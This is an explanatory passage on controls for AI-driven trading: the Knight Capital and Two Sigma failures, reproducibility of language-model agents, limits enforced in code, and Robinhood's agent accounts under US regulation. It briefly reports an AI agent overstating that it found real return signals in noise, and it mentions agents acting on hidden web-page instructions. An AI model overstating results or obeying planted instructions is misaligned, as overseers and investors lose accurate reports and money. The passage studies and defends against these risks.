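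The New York Stock Exchange was opening a programme for retail orders that day, and Knight had written new router code for it. The new code reused an on/off flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

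Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages didn't reveal the error, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the programme opened. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were filled. The 212 orders led to about 4 million executions, or roughly 19,000 per order.

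Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

By the end Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. On average these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. Many of them collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed in about a second at that rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to a control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router also had no check comparing the orders it sent with those it had received, which could have caught the fault without anyone knowing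 its cause.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which restored the old Power Peg code. They had not stopped the flagged orders, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the US market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. In that review, Knight confirmed that its existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, another Knight desk lost nearly $7.5 million because it was still quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems had similar gaps. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

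### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

Knight's change was an accident, but at Two Sigma, an investment manager that trades on the forecasts of computer models, an employee altered more than a dozen live models without permission. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, Two Sigma employees had recognised by March 2019 that access to the models' settings was too loose, and the firm waited until August 2023 to address the problem. It also failed to supervise the employee who made the changes.

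Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The penalties also covered a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a civil case against the former employee, and prosecutors announced criminal charges the same day. The complaint alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 the employee made at least 14 models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, presented the 14 as original, and collected millions of dollars in pay. Clients' trades then differed from the intended strategies in size, concentration and frequency. If the allegations are true, the changes began 32 months after the firm knew of the weaknesses.

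Copied forecasts are dangerous because they remove diversification without changing the number of models. Suppose two models each manage half of a portfolio. If each has a volatility of 10 per cent and their results are independent, the portfolio's volatility is about 7.1 per cent. If the second model starts copying the first, the portfolio's volatility rises to 10 per cent, but a reviewer who checks each model's volatility separately would see nothing unusual.

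### What makes up one version

In a portfolio system built on a language model, a one-line edit can have as much effect as the changes at Two Sigma did. Developers should keep constant the parts that don't need to change between tests and log the parts that do, such as prices.

| Part | What to fix or log | How a change can undo a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's exact version name, or the model file itself | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
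| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The full text and the template that inserts the data | A new sentence changes how much evidence the model wants before trading |
| Tools | Versions, permissions and any stored memory | A search tool ranks pages differently |
| Data feeds | Source, timestamps and what happens when a feed fails | The software substitutes a false price, as at Citigroup |
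| Sampling settings | Temperature (the randomness in word choice), seed and maximum reply length | The model runs out of room before it gives the weights |
| Order code | The program on every server, including unused functions | One server runs an old copy |
| Limits | Each cap, and who can edit it | A test under a $2,000 order cap does not cover a $20,000 cap |

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that eight of 11 models failed under a low limit on reply length and returned valid JSON under a higher one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses up the allowed length.

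A single sentence in the prompt can have a large effect. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents simulated monthly returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it could in 34 per cent of the 110 samples that contained no real signal. Liu then added a sentence instructing it to report success only if the evidence passed a 5 per cent significance test that accounted for everything it had tried. False discoveries fell to 3 per cent, but the share of real signals it found at the highest signal strength tested also fell, from 74 to 45 per cent.

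Keeping the model unchanged is harder, because most investors rent it from a provider. Liu could get two OpenAI models only under undated names, so they might change during the study. Liu therefore reran the old prompt alongside the new one. The old prompt gave false-discovery rates of 20 and 41 per cent, close to the original 16 and 44. A provider can also withdraw a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that four of its eight model variants were no longer available a month after the measurements.

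### Different answers from the same version

Wang's runs differed in their random seeds, but a model's answers can vary even when every setting stays the same. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness. The replies differed because the server groups requests into batches. The size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which word the model chooses.

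In tests on financial tasks, two small models gave identical replies in all 16 runs at temperature zero, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in 12.5 per cent of runs. Any difference in wording counted as a failure, so this measure matters more to an auditor who has to reproduce a document than to an investor who only needs the same portfolio weights.

Decisions also vary between runs, though less than wording does. When Liu repeated runs on the same data, two runs of the same commercial agent reached opposite conclusions 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) had six models trade Bitcoin through 2025, running each model five times at temperature zero. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with two runs choosing the same action on 88 per cent of days on average, but its final results still ranged from a gain of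 about 5 per cent to a loss of about 20 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's runs agreed on 36 to 48 per cent of days, and one run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even.

That test exaggerates the problem for a diversified portfolio, because every purchase used all the money and every sale sold everything. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven newer models what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. Repeating the same prompt changed the answer by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, or at most $420 on a $10,000 portfolio. When a household changed its answer to a risk question between two surveys, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. For a one-off allocation, a change in the client's stated risk tolerance can therefore matter far more than randomness in the model, but an agent that trades every day has many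 more chances to diverge.

One remedy is to have the model write trading rules as code, which makes the same trades whenever it gets the same data. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks, and it also gives a reviewer a fixed set of rules to examine. The developer has to save the code, because the model may produce different rules if asked again.

The same is true of systems that learn by training. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) repeatedly trained a portfolio allocator, which was not a language model, with the same configuration and random seed. Across runs, its test-period return relative to the benchmark ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 per cent. The order of calculations on the graphics processor differed between runs, and small differences grew during training. Retraining such a system therefore produces a new system that still needs testing, even if the approved procedure is followed.

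### What a model update can break

A model update can improve the average and still make some answers worse, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found across six benchmarks. Suppose the old model handles 80 of 100 test cases correctly, and the new one corrects 12 of the 20 failures but fails 8 cases the old one got right. The score rises from 80 to 84, but if one of those 8 is the case in which the model must refuse to put everything in one share, the update is worse for the investor.

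A newer model can get many cases wrong that the older one got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, Qwen 3.0 misjudged 22.6 per cent of the results that Qwen 2.5 had judged correctly. For an update of Google's Gemini Flash, the figure was 4.8 per cent with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. These figures may not apply to portfolios, but they are a good reason to test a new model with the exact prompt it will use. Switching to another provider's model is riskier still. According to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), three researchers could score the same company calls with models from different providers and reach three different results: a positive effect on share prices, a negative effect and no effect.

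Switching model versions can also break the output format. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude version wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. Either fault could stop a program that places orders from reading the portfolio weights. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper suggests was due to an unannounced change by the provider. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the result equally well, and telling the two apart would have required many runs on each day.

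### Releasing a change step by step

Suppose a developer wants a newer model to manage the $10,000 portfolio of stocks, bonds and cash. The developer first freezes the candidate system by saving every part in the table above and making no further edits. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on AI agents in institutional investing, suggests keeping one model version for a whole review cycle and archiving the prompts, outputs and model names behind each decision.

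The next step is to record a hash of each approved file, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, so code can check the running files against the approved ones every morning before trading. At Knight, this check would have exposed the eighth server. At Two Sigma, it could have revealed the altered settings if the employee could not also edit the stored hash. An investor cannot hash a model that runs on a provider's servers, and has to settle for logging the model's name and sending it the same test prompts each day.

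A second person then approves the release, and the developer should not be able to put it live alone. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. Software can enforce part of this separation. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, a system in which an AI agent may propose moving a strategy to the next stage, but separate code allows the move only after checking that the required evidence exists. QuantHarness completed 91 per cent of 97 strategy-building tasks correctly, compared with 74 to 85 per cent for rival systems, though that result does not show how much the approval step contributed. An investor working alone could at least wait a day between making a change and approving it.

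A changed system should be retested before it trades real money. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change, and checking for broken rules rather than different wording. The old version should run twice on the same cases to show how often its decisions vary when nothing has changed. If those two runs differ in 15 of 100 cases, and the new version's decisions differ from the old version's in 40, the update has changed the system's behaviour.

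Small changes in a failure rate take more runs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies. If invalid answers double from 2 to 4 per cent, n is about 1,140. That is feasible because these tests don't have to wait for the market, unlike a comparison of Sharpe ratios. The crisis replays need repeating as well.

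The new version then manages a small share of the money, say $500, while the old one keeps the rest. This limits losses and can expose errors that appear only with a real broker, but it is likely to miss rare faults. If the new version produces a bad allocation on one day in 100, a month of 21 trading days has only a 19 per cent chance of including one. A month without a bad allocation is therefore weak grounds for handing over the other $9,500, and each increase in funding needs its own conditions.

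If something goes wrong, the investor stops trading before restoring the previous approved version. The prompt, order code and limits have to be restored together, since Knight restored only one part and made things worse. The restored version will start with whatever the new one bought, so someone must check the holdings against the broker's records before trading resumes. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the investor can't restore that version and needs a fallback that doesn't use a model, such as equal weighting or keeping the current holdings.

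### When freezing is the greater risk

Freezing a system also preserves its faults. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after its last use, and Two Sigma made a needed fix more than four years late. A frozen language model may also lack information about a recent change in tax law or a new kind of fund unless the prompt includes it.

Updates may also improve results. In the Spanish study of stock recommendations, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found better returns in the later part of their ten months with every prompting strategy, and they credit the newer models. Market conditions also differed between the two parts, so the updates may not explain the improvement. Because the results combine several model versions, they are also a poor basis for predicting how any one version would perform.

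An approval with an expiry date is a reasonable compromise, because the team must decide whether to update the model before it is badly out of date or the provider withdraws it. Urgent repairs need a faster route. An investor could let anyone on the team halt trading or lower a cap immediately, with a review afterwards, but require every step for a change that raises a cap, adds a tool or replaces the model. The fast route should not let anyone swap code in a system that is still trading, because removing the new code at Knight probably looked like a safe repair.

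## Limits enforced outside the model

The same version of a language model can give a different allocation each time it runs, so freezing the version does not keep a portfolio within its mandate. Ordinary code can compare each proposed allocation with numeric limits and block or correct it before any order goes out. This check applies the same limits regardless of which model is used or how the prompt is worded.

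### Repairing a draft

Suppose a mandate caps each holding at 40 per cent, and a model proposes 60, 25 and 15 per cent in three funds. The code could reject the draft and ask again, or it could repair it. Euclidean projection replaces the draft with the nearest permitted allocation, which here means finding the weights that

minimise (w₁ − 0.60)² + (w₂ − 0.25)² + (w₃ − 0.15)²

subject to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 0.40

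The first fund's share has to fall by 20 percentage points. The formula squares each change, so two increases of 10 points produce a smaller total (10² + 10² = 200) than one increase of 20 (20² = 400), and the other two funds therefore get 10 points each. The result is 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The correction distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, is √(0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.245. On a $10,000 portfolio, the correction moves $2,000.

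Code can repair a portfolio that breaks the limits only if some portfolio meets all of them. If three funds must hold all the money but each is capped at 30 per cent, they can hold at most 90 per cent, so the code would need a fallback such as keeping the current holdings.

Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, tested projection on portfolios drawn from 16 exchange-traded funds. Their 72 scenarios combined three risk profiles with eight preferences meant to push a model towards a poor allocation, such as enthusiasm for gold or energy shares, with three variants of each combination. The code applied these caps:

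| Cap | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated annual volatility | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average yearly fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The final test used 21 held-out scenarios and ran three models on each in three ways, which gave 189 drafts. At least one cap was broken in 67.2 per cent of them. The rate was 81 per cent for direct answers, 67 per cent when the model criticised and revised its own draft, and 54 per cent when the software sampled five drafts and kept the one closest to compliance. Every conservative draft broke a cap. After projection, no portfolio broke a cap, and the calculation took about 0.06 seconds on average.

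The fall to zero follows from the mathematics if a permitted allocation exists and the software finds it. The 67.2 per cent figure depends heavily on the chosen caps and on prompts designed to cause trouble, so it does not estimate how often models break ordinary mandates.

The median correction distance was 0.066, equivalent to moving 4.7 per cent of the portfolio from one fund to another, but this includes the third of drafts that needed no repair. Kukreja and colleagues take the median as a sign that repair usually preserves the model's intent. Conservative drafts, however, needed corrections of about 0.22 to 0.46, equivalent to moving 16 to 33 per cent, so the repair software chose much of those portfolios. Kukreja and colleagues suggest showing users the distance, and an investor could also send every draft above a set distance to a human reviewer.

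### Permitted allocations that are still bad

The test measured compliance but not returns or trading costs. A repair can also make a portfolio riskier. Suppose the three funds in the example hold stocks, bonds and cryptocurrency, with volatilities of 16, 6 and 70 per cent, and move independently. The repair from 60/25/15 to 40/35/25 then raises the portfolio's volatility from 14.3 to 18.8 per cent. Projection onto a simple position cap treats 10 extra points of cryptocurrency the same as 10 extra points of bonds.

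A volatility cap would catch this case if the volatility estimate were right. BiasMix-Finance uses a fixed estimate of how the funds vary together, but real volatilities and correlations tend to rise in a crisis.

Caps can also rule out sensible portfolios. One conservative draft put all the money in AGG, a fund that holds thousands of US bonds. The code counted AGG as a single holding, so the draft broke the caps on fund size and concentration. If the 16-fund list's three bond funds together have a share b, the most even spread has to satisfy

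b² / 3 + (1 − b)² / 13 ≤ 0.12

which gives b ≤ 0.56. Any repair therefore puts at least 44 per cent of a conservative investor's money into stocks and gold. For someone who needs the money next year, the rejected draft may well be the better portfolio.

Position caps apply equally to good and bad forecasts. A portfolio with 40 per cent in a fund of large US companies, 40 per cent in a technology fund and 20 per cent in a chipmaker fund meets a 40 per cent cap, but all three funds could fall together. Limits on what a portfolio holds do not limit its drawdown, or fall from peak value, which PortBench tests separately.

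### What each limit bounds

The examples in this table are for a $10,000 portfolio that holds ordinary funds and has borrowed nothing.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position: at most 40% in one asset | The loss if that asset becomes worthless, $4,000 | Several assets falling together |
| Order size: at most $1,000 | The damage from one faulty order | Many faulty orders that each pass |
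| Turnover: at most 20% a month | Trading costs, about $36 a year at PortBench's rate | Poor trades within the limit |
| Leverage: total holdings no larger than the investor's own money | Losses beyond the $10,000 | Losing all of it |
| Loss stop: sell if a share falls 10% | The loss in a gradual fall | A sudden fall past the stop |
| Kill switch | Unfilled and future orders | Losses on existing holdings |

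Some limits also conflict. A tight turnover limit could block a sale required by a loss stop, so whoever writes the rules has to decide which takes priority. If the code checks a position limit only at purchase, later price changes can push the position above it. For example, if an asset at the 40 per cent cap rises by 20 per cent and the rest of the portfolio stays flat, its share becomes 44.4 per cent.

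Pending orders can defeat a position limit in another way. Suppose an account holds $3,500 of a fund with a $4,000 limit, and an agent sends five $500 orders in quick succession. If the code counts only filled orders, each one passes and the holding reaches $6,000. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets legally binding controls for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires them to count an order as soon as they send it. It also describes a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle can catch repeated small orders that each pass an order-size limit, and it might have stopped the stream of such orders at Knight early.

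A kill switch that cancels every order also removes any stop orders waiting at the broker, so the investor needs a separate plan for which holdings to keep and which to sell.

A blocked order is sometimes legitimate, such as when an investor deliberately makes an unusually large sale. The European Commission allows a firm to submit such an order only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after the firm's risk function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the trader could override soft blocks without anyone else's approval. Code should also block any order for which it lacks a current price.

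Many systems do not have these controls. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 systems that use language models to trade options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Ten of the 22 that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and 17 of the 26 can trade without a mandatory human step. Only five enforce monitoring with a kill switch.

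The count of ten may overstate how common pre-trade limits are. Six of the ten systems come from a group that Wang and Saxena picked to show a variety of designs. Among the other systems that can place orders, 4 of 15 have such limits. The count could also be too low, because Wang and Saxena relied on public documentation and would have missed any undocumented limit.

A cap on order size may not limit the loss from trading options. Suppose an investor who owns no shares receives $200 for a contract that obliges them to sell 100 shares at $100 each. If the price rises to $150, they must buy the shares for $15,000 and sell them for $10,000, losing $4,800 after counting the $200. Each further dollar increase in the price adds $100 to the loss, even though the order was for a single contract. Code can prevent this by calculating the largest possible loss before sending the order, as 4 of the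 22 systems do.

### Prices that jump past a stop

A stop order to sell becomes a market order once the price falls to a set level, and then fills at whatever price buyers offer. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns that an investor with a stop at $50 could receive significantly less in a fast-moving market.

Suppose an investor owns 50 shares bought at $100, with a stop-loss order at $90. The shares close at $92, bad news arrives overnight, and they open at $75. The order then sells them at about $75, for a loss of $1,250 instead of the planned $500. No one traded at $90, so a faster computer would not have helped. A stop-limit order sets a minimum sale price, but here it would leave the investor still holding the shares if they fell further.

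Stop orders can also trigger a sale too early. In *Regulatory Notice 16-19*, FINRA tells firms to warn customers that a brief, dramatic price change can trigger a stop order, and the price may recover after the sale.

Limiting the size of the position makes a jump less harmful. A common rule is

number of shares = money at risk / (purchase price − stop price)

If the investor will risk $50 on shares bought at $100 with a stop at $90, the rule allows five shares. If the price then drops straight past the stop to $75, the loss is $125, which is two and a half times the planned amount but only 1.25 per cent of a $10,000 portfolio. The rule also needs a limit on position size, because a stop at $99 would allow 50 shares and could put half the portfolio in one company.

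A daily loss limit on the whole portfolio does not cap its drawdown. A portfolio that loses 2.9 per cent a day for five days never reaches a 3 per cent daily limit, but it falls 13.7 per cent in total.

### Fixed rules around agents that edit themselves

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a system that combines most of these limits. Its nine language-model agents trade US shares and funds without human approval and can propose changes to their own instructions. They can add to the prompts of six agents, but they cannot alter the code that calculates orders and enforces limits, or the prompts of the two agents that review risk and existing positions, because the format for proposing a change has no option that refers to that code or those two prompts.

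The portfolio-managing agent proposes target weights, and code turns them into orders. The code blocks any purchase that would

- put more than 20 per cent of the portfolio in one holding, 40 per cent in one sector or 90 per cent in the market overall;
- require borrowed money;
- lack a stop;
- follow a loss of 3 per cent that day.

A model-based risk manager then reviews the plans that pass the code's checks. It can reject or shrink a plan, but it cannot approve an order that the code has blocked. If the risk manager's reply is invalid, the plan does not go ahead. Separate code checks the account every 30 minutes, and after a 3 per cent daily loss it cancels pending purchases and sells the holdings. The same formula sets the size of each position to limit the money at risk. Because a very close stop-loss would produce a huge position, the code moves the stop further away when a typical day's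 price movement could reach it.

Steward ran for 102 trading days, from 8 April to 10 September 2026, on live prices but with simulated money. It gained 5.0 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for the index fund SPY. Its maximum drawdown was also larger, at 6.0 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent. Steward had only 56 per cent of its money invested on average, but a mix of 56 per cent SPY and 44 per cent Treasury bills would have gained 7.5 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 2.5 per cent.

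That is a poor result, but the period is too short for a firm conclusion about skill. Steward's Sharpe ratio was 1.39 and SPY's was 2.28. The standard error of that difference is about 2, by the approximation used earlier for comparing two portfolios. Feng and colleagues do not claim that Steward can beat the market. They also kept the code and prompts fixed only from 16 July, so the record combines several versions. Rules that agents cannot edit still need protection against careless changes by people.

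The most impressive part of Steward's record came between 22 June and 29 July, when it lost 0.3 per cent while a fund of semiconductor shares fell 24.6 per cent. This was mostly because the agents had sold their semiconductor holdings in May, not because of the fixed rules. The 3 per cent daily-loss rule never triggered a sale during the trial, so the live record doesn't show how well it works.

A backtest covering 2015 to 2026 provides more evidence by testing the rules without language models. It simulates buying the ten shares with the strongest recent price rises each week.

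| Rules in force | Maximum drawdown | Drawdown in the 2026 semiconductor fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 46% |
| Stops only | 61% | 51% |
| All except stops | 36% | 27% |
| All except the daily-loss rule | 60% | 39% |
| All | 33% | 27% |

The daily-loss rule made the largest difference, while stops alone did not reduce the maximum drawdown and made the 2026 loss worse. The backtest correctly accounts for price jumps: when a share opens below its stop price, the stop is filled at the opening price. With randomly chosen shares, the full rules reduced the maximum drawdown in all 50 trials, from a median of 37 to 28 per cent, but also reduced the median yearly return from 17 to 14 per cent. Feng and colleagues selected the list of shares in 2026, so hindsight inflates the returns and only the comparison between rules is meaningful. The rules limited losses in this test, but a 27 per cent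 loss would still have exceeded the drawdown limit of PortBench's balanced profile.

### Giving advice access to money as evidence builds

Steward's agents could use the whole account, within its limits, from the first day. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues propose withholding money until the predictions have a track record. They developed this design after their trading rule failed on 82 new stocks. Their predictions came from a simple statistical model, but the same procedure could work for advice from a language model.

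The software starts with a fallback portfolio that ignores the predictions. It can tilt this portfolio slightly towards the predictions or against them, and it tracks how each version would have done over five trading days, whether or not it used that version. A tilt can receive money only if it has at least 25 completed results and, over the last 50,

average gain over the fallback − 1.645 × standard error > 0

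If neither tilt meets this condition, the software abstains, meaning it holds the fallback portfolio. Suppose the last 50 gains average 0.10 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The standard error is 0.5 / √50 = 0.07, so the result is −0.02 and the software abstains. With an average of 0.15 per cent, the result would be +0.03 and the tilt could receive money.

The paper acknowledges that this test is too lenient, because a new five-day result starts every day, so neighbouring results overlap. If 50 overlapping results contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error in the example is 0.16, and the tilt with the 0.15 per cent average also fails.

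Two further limits apply even when the evidence looks good. Before each tilt, the software reserves the tilt's worst-case loss from a fixed budget, which must also cover losses that earlier, unfinished tilts could still cause. In addition, 80 per cent of the initial capital always follows the fallback, so the predictions can affect only the remaining 20 per cent.

On the 82 stocks, the software abstained from 62 per cent of decisions, and the portfolio was never more than 15.9 basis points behind the fallback, or about $16 for every $10,000 in the fallback. With neither the evidence test nor the loss budget, the worst shortfall was 26.8 basis points. With the loss budget alone it was 10.6, so adding the evidence test did not reduce the shortfall on these data. Simulations gave better support for the test, as the software abstained 98 per cent of the time when the predictions contained no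 information and about a third of the time when they did.

This protection is relative to the fallback. A low-turnover portfolio of the same 82 stocks, built on the same fallback rule, had a maximum drawdown of 37 per cent. An investor who cannot bear a loss that large needs a safer fallback, no matter how strictly the predictions are tested.

If a provider replaces the language model, the count of completed results should restart from zero. If a new five-day period starts each trading day, it takes about six weeks to complete 25 results, and the new version would have no access to the money during that time.

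## AI agents at retail brokers and the rules that apply

Investors who write their own trading software can build in all of these limits, but most people who want an agent will use one through a broker, with whatever limits the broker offers. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect agents.

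### What Robinhood's customers control

To use an agent, a Robinhood customer opens a separate "agentic" account and deposits money in it. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the agent can trade only with that money. The customer gets a phone notification after each trade, can follow the agent's activity in a live feed, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. If the agent buys only shares and borrows nothing, the customer can't lose more than the deposit.

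The separate account does much less to protect the customer's data. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell note on LexBlog that a connected agent can read account numbers, balances, positions and past orders across all the customer's accounts. Robinhood warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms.

Disconnecting an agent may also be weaker than a kill switch. Robinhood describes it as a way to pause trading and does not mention open orders. The company warns in its disclosures that agents' strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

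Robinhood customers can choose whether to approve an agent's trades. According to LexBlog, they could set an agent to trade without asking first. At the launch in May, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". The manual approval it advertised was an opt-in feature for agents' credit card purchases.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version built into its app. By default, the customer must approve each trade. They can turn this setting off at any time, which changes their role from human in the loop to human on the loop for every later order.

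A planned feature called Loops will give customers a reason to turn approval off. A Loop is an instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, such as a strategy that runs overnight, when the customer is asleep and can't approve orders.

At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood said that options, cryptocurrency and futures would follow. By 10 July, the law firm Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) described options and cryptocurrency trading by agents as already available. When an agent trades options, a separate account may no longer limit losses to the amount deposited. Few of the options agents that Wang and Saxena examined calculate the largest possible loss before they trade.

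More than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September. Roberts reports that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure is for uses of its tools, which include market data as well as orders. That is about 200 uses per account per day, most of them presumably requests for information. Roberts also wrote that all customers would get the built-in agents that week, while Robinhood said they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

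Robinhood accepts very little responsibility for what agents do. It states in its May disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. The company does keep records that let its support staff check what a customer asked for and what the agent did, but these can help settle a dispute only after the trade.

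The disclaimer is easier to defend for an agent that the customer brings than for one that Robinhood provides. With Robinhood Agents, the company chooses which models to offer, connects them to the account and charges for their use. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend.

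### The case for wider access

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, argues that agents give ordinary customers tools that only hedge funds, banks and trading firms used to have. Some of the benefits are plausible even if the agent can't forecast prices. In one of Robinhood's examples, an agent checks a long-term investor's portfolio, finds it holds too much of one sector, and rebalances it, which many people never do for themselves.

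An official connection may also be safer than the alternatives. Robinhood's announcement mentions the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" that customers of other brokers rely on. Without an official connection, someone determined to use an agent might give it the password to their main account, where it could trade with all their savings. A broker that refused to allow agents would lose the chance to require a separate account and a record of the agent's trades.

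But Wang's 91 trading runs showed no detectable sign of skill, which suggests that access to professional tools does not bring professional results. Most of Robinhood's optional data services cost $5 to $30 a month. On a $10,000 account, a $10 monthly subscription costs 1.2 per cent a year, and the $30 options service costs 3.6 per cent. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026 and will charge for the others by use. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, though an agent that researches all night could cost much more.

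### What young investors think protects them

A disclaimer shifts risk fairly only if customers understand it. The UK's FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, and International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reported the results in August 2026.

Two thirds of respondents regularly use AI for help with investing. Fifty-six per cent trust AI tools, compared with 46 per cent for the traditional press and 29 per cent for social media influencers. Forty-four per cent wrongly believe that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Almost a third think they could get compensation from the UK's deposit and investment protection scheme or its financial ombudsman if the AI's advice turned out badly.

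Seventy-three per cent of the same people know that AI can be wrong, and 86 per cent understand that they need to check its sources. Even so, 38 per cent would make an investment decision based only on what an AI told them. They seem to misunderstand who bears the losses from AI's mistakes more than whether it makes them. The survey covered AI tools in general, so people who give an agent real money to invest may be better informed, or more trusting.

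### The letter to the SEC

Seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives raised the question of responsibility in a letter to the SEC, published by Rep. Foster's office (2026) on 23 June. They quoted Robinhood's disclosures almost word for word without naming the company. They accepted that agents may help investors make better decisions.

Their 13 questions include:

- Did the SEC approve agentic trading, or give any broker formal guidance, before it started?
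- Does a broker owe a customer less when the customer uses a third-party agent?
- When must an AI developer register as a broker or investment adviser?
- Has the SEC required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades?
- Has it assessed the risk that agents act on invented facts, social media rumours or hidden instructions in web pages?
- Does it have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act?

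The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest, such as when an app steers customers towards trades that earn the firm more.

They asked for written answers by 31 July 2026. Two months after that date, Roberts still described legal liability for a bad agent trade as unclear.

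### What US law requires

Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 and lets an AI agent trade without the customer's approval. The agent misreads a headline and puts all the money into one drug company. The company's shares then fall by 60 per cent, and the customer loses $6,000.

The market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, would not have stopped the order. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, which may be the customer's own broker or another firm it passes orders to. That broker must block orders that exceed preset credit limits, are far out of line in price or size, or look like duplicates. It must control these checks itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify each year that they comply with the rule. A $10,000 purchase of an ordinary share from a fully funded account passes all these checks. The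 rule protects the market and the broker from faulty orders, but it doesn't require the broker to check whether an allocation suits the customer.

Supervision rules don't help much with a customer's own agent either, because FINRA requires brokers to supervise the people who work for them, and the agent doesn't work for the broker. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, so a broker that uses a model to advise its customers does have to supervise that use.

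Regulation Best Interest deals more directly with the quality of a trade. When a broker recommends an investment to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest and consider the risks, costs and alternatives. A broker would struggle to defend a recommendation to put all of someone's savings into one drug company. However, the duty applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, and Robinhood states that it does not recommend the agents that customers connect.

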